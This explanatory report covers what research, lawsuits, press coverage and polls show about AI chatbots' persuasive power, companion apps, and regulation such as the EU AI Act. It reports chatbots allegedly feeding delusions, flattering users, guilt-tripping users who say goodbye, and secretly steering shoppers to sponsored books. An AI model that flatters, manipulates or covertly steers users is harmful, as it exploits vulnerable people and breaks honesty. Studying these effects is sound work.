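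#### Chatbots compared with people and word games

Other trials compared chatbots with an alternative. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with 296 first-year students. Each day, they texted a student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive AI called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, even though Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved students' mood compared with journaling.

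The students who had texted a person were also the most likely to carry on after the study. Similarly, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

These results are evidence against the idea that companion chatbots quickly make the average person dependent on them. They are weaker evidence about people who seek one out, since most of Fang and colleagues' participants had never used a companion app, and first-year students have plenty of other people to talk to. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the UBC study, thinks AI companions might still help people who are more isolated, such as some elderly adults.

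These trials also did not test whether attachment leads to influence, since no companion tried to persuade its user to adopt a political view or buy something after weeks of friendship. People would probably be more open to persuasion from a companion they liked than from a stranger, but the size of that advantage is unknown.

### Delusions, suicide and other severe cases

The harms alleged in court are far more serious than any these trials measured. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't. They allege that ChatGPT fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. More than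 a dozen private lawsuits allege similar harms. OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

Lawsuits can't show how common such cases are. Many families would never sue, and others may blame a chatbot for a crisis that had other causes. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would become delusional or suicidal in any given week even without chatbots. To estimate how many cases chatbots cause, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use them, or check whether crises become more frequent after a change such as OpenAI's sycophantic update.

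#### How rare harm can coexist with a small average effect

Suppose that a chatbot severely harms 1 in every 100,000 users. More than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to a figure that Jones and colleagues cite, and among 700 million that would be 7,000 people. Suppose also that each of them moves 80 points on a 100-point scale of some delusional belief, while nobody else moves at all. The average change would be:

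80 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0008 points

No experiment could detect that. A trial with 3,000 participants would have about a 97% chance of including no such person, even if it recruited at random from all users. Researchers also watch participants for signs of distress, as Kirk and colleagues did, which makes severe harm even less likely.

A trial without any severe cases is therefore only weakly reassuring. A rule of thumb in statistics is that if something happens to none of *n* people, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in *n*. For a trial with 2,028 people, that is about 1 in 680, or roughly a million people among 700 million users. Small average effects are good evidence that chatbots aren't transforming most users' minds, but they don't show whether a vulnerable minority is safe.

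#### Why harm doesn't show an ability to steer people

Amodei's warning about brainwashing starts from "AI psychosis". The allegations, if true, support that starting point by showing that some people's beliefs can change drastically during long contact with a chatbot, which short experiments gave little reason to expect.

Showing that chatbots can brainwash people into a chosen ideology would take much more evidence. A sycophantic chatbot can harm people without steering them towards a particular belief. When it encourages one man's belief that he has discovered a new physics and another's that his neighbours are spying on him, it amplifies what each man brought to it. OpenAI did not want anybody to hold either belief, and it withdrew the update that made its model more flattering. To show steering, investigators would have to find many users of one chatbot moving towards the same belief,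 including users who had no leaning towards that belief at the start, and whoever controlled the chatbot would have to have chosen the belief in advance.

The severe cases could still be useful to someone with bad intentions. An operator who could recognise unusually suggestible users might target them, as scammers already target people who seem lonely and trusting.

Some companion apps already push users to keep chatting. An audit cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six major apps responded to goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as making users feel guilty or hinting at what they would miss. In an experiment with ordinary adults, these tactics significantly increased engagement. They serve the companies' interests, whether the companies wrote the lines deliberately or the models picked them up in training. But keeping someone in a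 conversation a little longer is a much weaker form of influence than choosing what they believe.

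## How claims about AI persuasion shape the public debate

Few people read the papers on these experiments. Most hear about them from headlines, newsletters and sales pitches, and the claims often become stronger as they spread. These stronger claims matter even if AI has little influence in ordinary life, because companies, voters and lawmakers act on what they believe it can do.

### From a preprint to "superpersuasion"

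The contest with debaters and canvassers is a useful case because the researchers later reworded their claims. In June 2026 they released the study as a preprint, a paper that journal reviewers have not yet assessed, under the title *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The title was a fair summary of the results, since none of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. But it left out that every conversation was typed.

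Clark (2026) called the results "definitive" in *Import AI 462* on 22 June and put "Superpersuasion" in the headline. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose Claude models were the most persuasive in the contest. He was more careful in the article itself, where he limited the claim to text and explained that people could tie with an AI that had to write at human length and speed.

Four days later, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes guidance on computer security, issued a note that also presented the result as "superpersuasion". The word suggests that people can hardly resist the AI, but about half of those who initially opposed its position still didn't agree with it afterwards. The note also wrongly described the preprint as peer-reviewed. A security manager who read only the note would have thought the researchers claimed more than they did, and would have had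 too much confidence in that claim.

In late July, Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* called the results "unequivocal" and predicted that AI would become even more persuasive because it had won through knowledge and speed, and both keep improving. The argument about speed is weak because the AI already answered in under a second, so the limit is now how fast people can read.

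Techdirt also quoted Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, who takes a calmer view. He thinks it is good news that people respond to facts, because reality then limits what anyone can talk them into. But that limit is weaker if people can't tell which claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People who heard more inaccurate claims were also just as likely to feel they had learned a lot.

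In November, the researchers revised the paper:

| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* | *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* |
| Whom AI beat, according to the conclusion | "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit" | "the expert humans we tested" |
| AI's effect on attitudes 5–10 months later | Not yet measured | 1.9 points, down from 12.9 |
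| AI's lead over canvassers in donations | 10.8 pence | 14.7 pence |

The revision also listed more limitations, such as the ban on pasting in prepared answers and the absence of experienced salespeople and negotiators. But a new donation estimate raised the AI's reported effectiveness from "nearly 3x" that of the canvassers to "more than 3x". The paper's closing sentence, which Clark had quoted in June, still says the question is "no longer whether AI can out-persuade humans", without mentioning text.

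Anyone writing in June could have mentioned that more than half of the effect in the "levers" study had disappeared within a month, but could not have reported the ten-month result, because the follow-up survey took place in September.

### How the press covered the 2025 study

Coverage of that earlier study had varied even more. Hackenburg and colleagues opened its abstract by noting "widespread fears" about AI's influence over beliefs. Journalists mostly covered the paper alongside Lin and colleagues' election experiments, published the same day in December.

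The universities' press offices stressed different points. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg described the "remarkable persuasive power" of conversational AI. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* said that there are probably psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded, and that the conditions in which AI persuades best may be the hardest to achieve in the real world.

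Beckwith's *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, from the journal's publisher, opens with the finding that even small, openly available chatbots can persuade effectively. That is true, but the small model with the best-known gain in persuasiveness used a specially trained version of GPT-4o to choose its replies.

In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, who worked on both papers, called the effect on US voters "not a huge effect", though bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. Vanguard reported his view that the effects were enough to sway a significant proportion of voting decisions. These descriptions sound quite different, and an editor could have written either an alarming headline or a dull one from the same interview. Both are reasonable, since a couple of points is a small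 change in one person's opinion but can decide a close election.

At the other extreme, the technology site Ars Technica reported that the chatbots fell "far short of superhuman" persuasiveness. That is right if "superhuman" means irresistible, because the "levers" study found them nowhere near that. But the study had no human persuaders, so it couldn't show whether AI was better or worse than people at persuasion.

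#### Four times or ten times as good as an advertisement?

Journalists also gave different figures for how persuasive chatbots are compared with television advertisements. A caption in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, a New York Times story by Myers and Rosenbluth, put the persuasive effect of a brief conversation at roughly four times that of a traditional television advertisement. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson put the figure at ten times, according to *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда* ("AI bots have become frighteningly good at political propaganda"), Investor.bg's Bulgarian version of her column.

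Both figures probably come from the election experiments. If an advertisement moves opinion of a candidate by about 1 point on a 0–100 scale, the answer depends on which chatbot result one divides by it:

| Chatbot result | Shift | Compared with an advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot | Almost 4 points | About 4 times |
| Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland | Up to 10 points | Up to 10 times |
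| Each chatbot's share of the gap among all US participants | About 1.5 points | About 1.5 times |

The second row compares Canadians and Poles with Americans who watched American advertisements, so it partly measures how firmly people in each country already held their opinions. The last row is the fairest comparison for the US presidential race, and it would have made a less striking headline than the others.

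Olson was more careful about the difficulty of reaching people. She estimated that a moderately funded campaign could set up such a chatbot within weeks for about $50,000 of computing, but noted that the researchers had to pay people to take part. By Chen and colleagues' figures, $50,000 of computing would cover a million conversations at about 5 cents each. Recruiting a million people at the $2.64 they paid per conversation would cost more than $2.6 million, if that many people were willing to talk at all.

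Some explanations in the coverage have also quickly become outdated. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington suspected that facts make chatbots, but not humans, more persuasive because people see other humans as more fallible than machines. In the 2026 contest, however, human persuaders who made more factual claims also did better, so chatbots and humans may not differ in this way.

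### Who gains from large claims

When an AI company warns that its model is dangerously persuasive, it also advertises the model. In 2024, Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* reported that each generation of its models wrote more persuasive arguments than the last, and that arguments by the newest, Claude 3 Opus, showed no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness from those by human writers. Publishing such results helps outsiders prepare for misuse, but it also signals to customers and investors that the product keeps getting better. Altman's and Musk's forecasts of superhuman persuasion have both effects too, whatever their reasons for making them.

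Businesses that don't build AI can also use these claims. MarketSmart's *The End of Human Fundraising?*, an article for charity fundraisers, says "the end of human fundraising is here" and calls the people in the donation experiment "real donors", though they were survey participants deciding how much of a £1 bonus to give away. It gives Claude's advantage as "nearly 3x", then as "3x" a line later. Its subtitle says AI makes face-to-face relationships more valuable than ever, which turns the alarming claim into a reason to invest in human fundraisers.

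Campaign consultants have a financial incentive to say that chatbots win votes, because a candidate who believes it may hire a firm that runs them. Research papers can also cite vendors' material. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues' revised paper cites a case study by Convos, a company whose software scores voters for campaigns, as evidence that campaigns now use AI to hold text conversations. The case study is a reasonable source for that, since a vendor knows what its customers do, but it would be a poor source on whether the conversations won any votes.

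Critics can spread exaggerated claims too. In a 2021 essay, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product and then condemns the product for being so powerful. A campaigner who warns that chatbots can reprogram voters, for example, accepts the seller's description of the product. Researchers and safety organisations also get more attention, and perhaps more funding, when a risk looks large.

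None of this shows that a given claim is false. Clark had an interest in the contest's result but still described the main limits accurately. Companies also sometimes gain from modest claims. A firm may want advertisers to believe that its chatbot changes minds, but want a court hearing a case about a user's delusions to believe that it doesn't. Independent checks of the effect are a better guide than a company's motives. Academic and government researchers have checked Claude's advantage in typed arguments, but nobody independent has checked most vendors' claims about votes or sales.

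### The Cambridge Analytica precedent

Much of today's debate repeats an earlier one. In 2014, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan ran a personality quiz that collected data from the Facebook accounts of its users and their friends. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, which worked for several American campaigns, including Donald Trump's in 2016. The company told clients that it could use personality profiles to influence voters.

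In 2018 a former employee, Christopher Wylie, described the operation to newspapers as a tool for psychological warfare. Many critics of the company believed its sales pitch, even though its executives had admitted to the New York Times in 2017 that they had not used personality profiling in the Trump campaign.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, ended its investigation of Cambridge Analytica in October 2020 and concluded that the company had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. The company had claimed in its marketing to hold more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, which the regulator thought might be an exaggeration. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the accuracy of the company's predictions. The regulator also found that the company had not been involved in the Brexit referendum beyond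 some early work with the UK Independence Party.

Cambridge Analytica did misuse people's data. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission ruled that the company had deceived Facebook users about what it collected, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the commission's charges over its own privacy practices.

None of these inquiries measured whether the company's advertisements changed anyone's vote, so they don't prove that its methods failed. They do show that the public had very little evidence for the powers that both the company and its critics described. Even so, personalisation has been a recurring worry since Cambridge Analytica, according to Simon, although adding personal information has made chatbots only slightly more persuasive.

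Exaggerated claims can also distract from better-documented harms. A voter who heard that Cambridge Analytica could control minds, then learned that it couldn't, might have dismissed the whole affair, even though companies had taken and shared personal data without proper consent. Someone could similarly conclude that because chatbots can't brainwash the public, nobody needs to worry about slanted product recommendations or fraud.

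### What the public believes

In Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,591 US adults, 85% thought it likely or very likely that political content created by AI would spread misleading information about the 2026 midterms. The figure was above 80% among supporters of both parties.

The 85% were probably right, because a single fake video that fooled nobody could make their prediction come true. But they could predict this without believing that AI would change people's votes. Although people widely expected AI to mislead, only 26% chose misleading information when Marist Poll asked for the biggest threat to safe and secure elections, while 33% chose voter fraud. In January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT, 35% had chosen misleading information.

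The same poll found that confidence in state and local governments to run fair elections had fallen from 76% in October 2024 to 66%. It would be easy to blame warnings about AI, but the pattern doesn't fit:

| | Confident in October 2024 | Confident in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 88% | 72% |
| Independents | 76% | 65% |
| Republicans | 67% | 70% |

Republicans were about as likely as everyone else to expect AI misinformation, yet their confidence held steady. Party politics is a better explanation than expectations about AI, since a Republican had won the presidency in between. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found a similar reversal. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with high trust in federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Concern about AI's role in misinformation stayed high throughout.

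People's confidence that they can recognise the truth also hardly changed over those two years. AP-NORC (2026) reported in the survey's press release that 37% found it easy to know whether information is true. That figure should have dropped if alarm about AI were persuading many people that nothing can be believed.

#### Whether warnings themselves do damage

Unlike polls, experiments can separate the effect of warnings from the effects of other events. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme, 2023) tested several kinds of message about misinformation on 1,305 people and found that warnings about the threat could make accurate news seem less credible. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) found that alarming accounts of disinformation left Americans less satisfied with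 their democracy and more supportive of strict rules on online speech.

Neither experiment tested warnings about persuasive chatbots, and people who read one alarming text may soon forget it. But together with DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that accusations of bias made ChatGPT less effective at correcting economic misconceptions, the experiments are a good reason to make such warnings specific. A warning that AI can manipulate anyone gives people a reason to distrust accurate information too. If they are told instead that a particular chatbot works for a campaign and will leave out the other side, they know what to look for.

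In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a survey of 1,000 Americans, 73.7% thought campaigns should always disclose when they use AI to write messages. More people would penalise a candidate for using AI than would not care or would approve, which gives candidates a reason to hide it unless the law requires disclosure. But a label that only discloses AI use may do little to protect voters, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that such a label didn't make a campaign's chatbot any less persuasive.

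### What companies and lawmakers did

OpenAI's first safety framework ranked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In 2024, the company rated GPT-4o just above the threshold for "Medium" on persuasion and "Low" in every other category. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the framework and required each remaining risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

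The persuasive effects that researchers have measured fit those tests badly because they are modest and mostly fade. But the tests suit sudden harms, so a slow loss of independent judgment among hundreds of millions of users could be very serious and still fail the test of immediacy. OpenAI no longer commits to measuring persuasion as a possible catastrophic risk before each release.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

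This standard is more demanding than beating human persuaders. A model could win every debate in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest without meeting it, because changing someone's mind about the pension age doesn't cause them severe harm. It is also harder to test, because experiments can't ethically put people at risk of severe harm.

The European Union chose to regulate particular uses. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

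1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, to them or to somebody else.

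A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in similarly harmful ways. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Systems meant to influence how people vote count as high-risk under the Act, which brings extra duties but not a ban.

The four conditions exclude many kinds of AI persuasion. A chatbot that openly argued for a policy with accurate facts would be legal however persuasive it was. The chatbots that secretly steered shoppers towards sponsored e-books would probably meet the first three conditions but fail the fourth, because the worst outcome was a slightly less suitable book. Consumer law might still apply to them. An AI that romanced a lonely person into handing over their savings would clearly meet all four, but the criminals who would use one already ignore the laws against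 fraud.

The law has an advantage over much of the public debate because a court can decide what an AI system did to people, and whether they were harmed, without deciding whether AI is superhuman. A system that is only weakly manipulative could still break the law many times if it talks to ten million people, some of them desperate.

### The opposite mistake

People who dismiss AI's abilities have a poor record too. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The largest errors came from the public and from superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath test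 by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

Todd's results are a reason to take company leaders' forecasts about AI's abilities seriously, despite the leaders' incentives. The results are weaker evidence that forecasts about persuasion are reliable, because persuasion depends on the listener as well as the model. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the abilities of every model released since 2024 and still have overestimated how many voters would reply to a chatbot's text message.

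Sceptics have nonetheless been wrong about persuasion itself. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that earlier AI systems could not match professional debaters. The best known, IBM's Project Debater, was described in *Nature* in 2021. As late as May 2025, the studies that Hölbling and colleagues combined found AI and people about equally persuasive. Anyone who concluded from this that AI had reached a natural limit would have been wrong within about a year.

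Tadepalli risks a similar mistake. His essay's answer to whether AI's persuasiveness in studies carries over to the real world is a flat "no", although the midterms couldn't have revealed a small effect. Tadepalli also uses persuasion as a test case for whether AI's progress will extend to other tasks that are hard to score, such as AI research. If nobody has measured AI's persuasiveness well, it can't support conclusions about those tasks. Linch is more cautious, and thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

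An election with little apparent AI manipulation is especially easy to over-interpret, because it has several possible explanations. The technology may not work on voters, or campaigns may not yet have learned to use it well. Companies and officials may also have blocked the worst attempts, in which case the warnings helped. These explanations call for different responses, and someone who wrongly assumes that the technology doesn't work may cut the teams that blocked those attempts.
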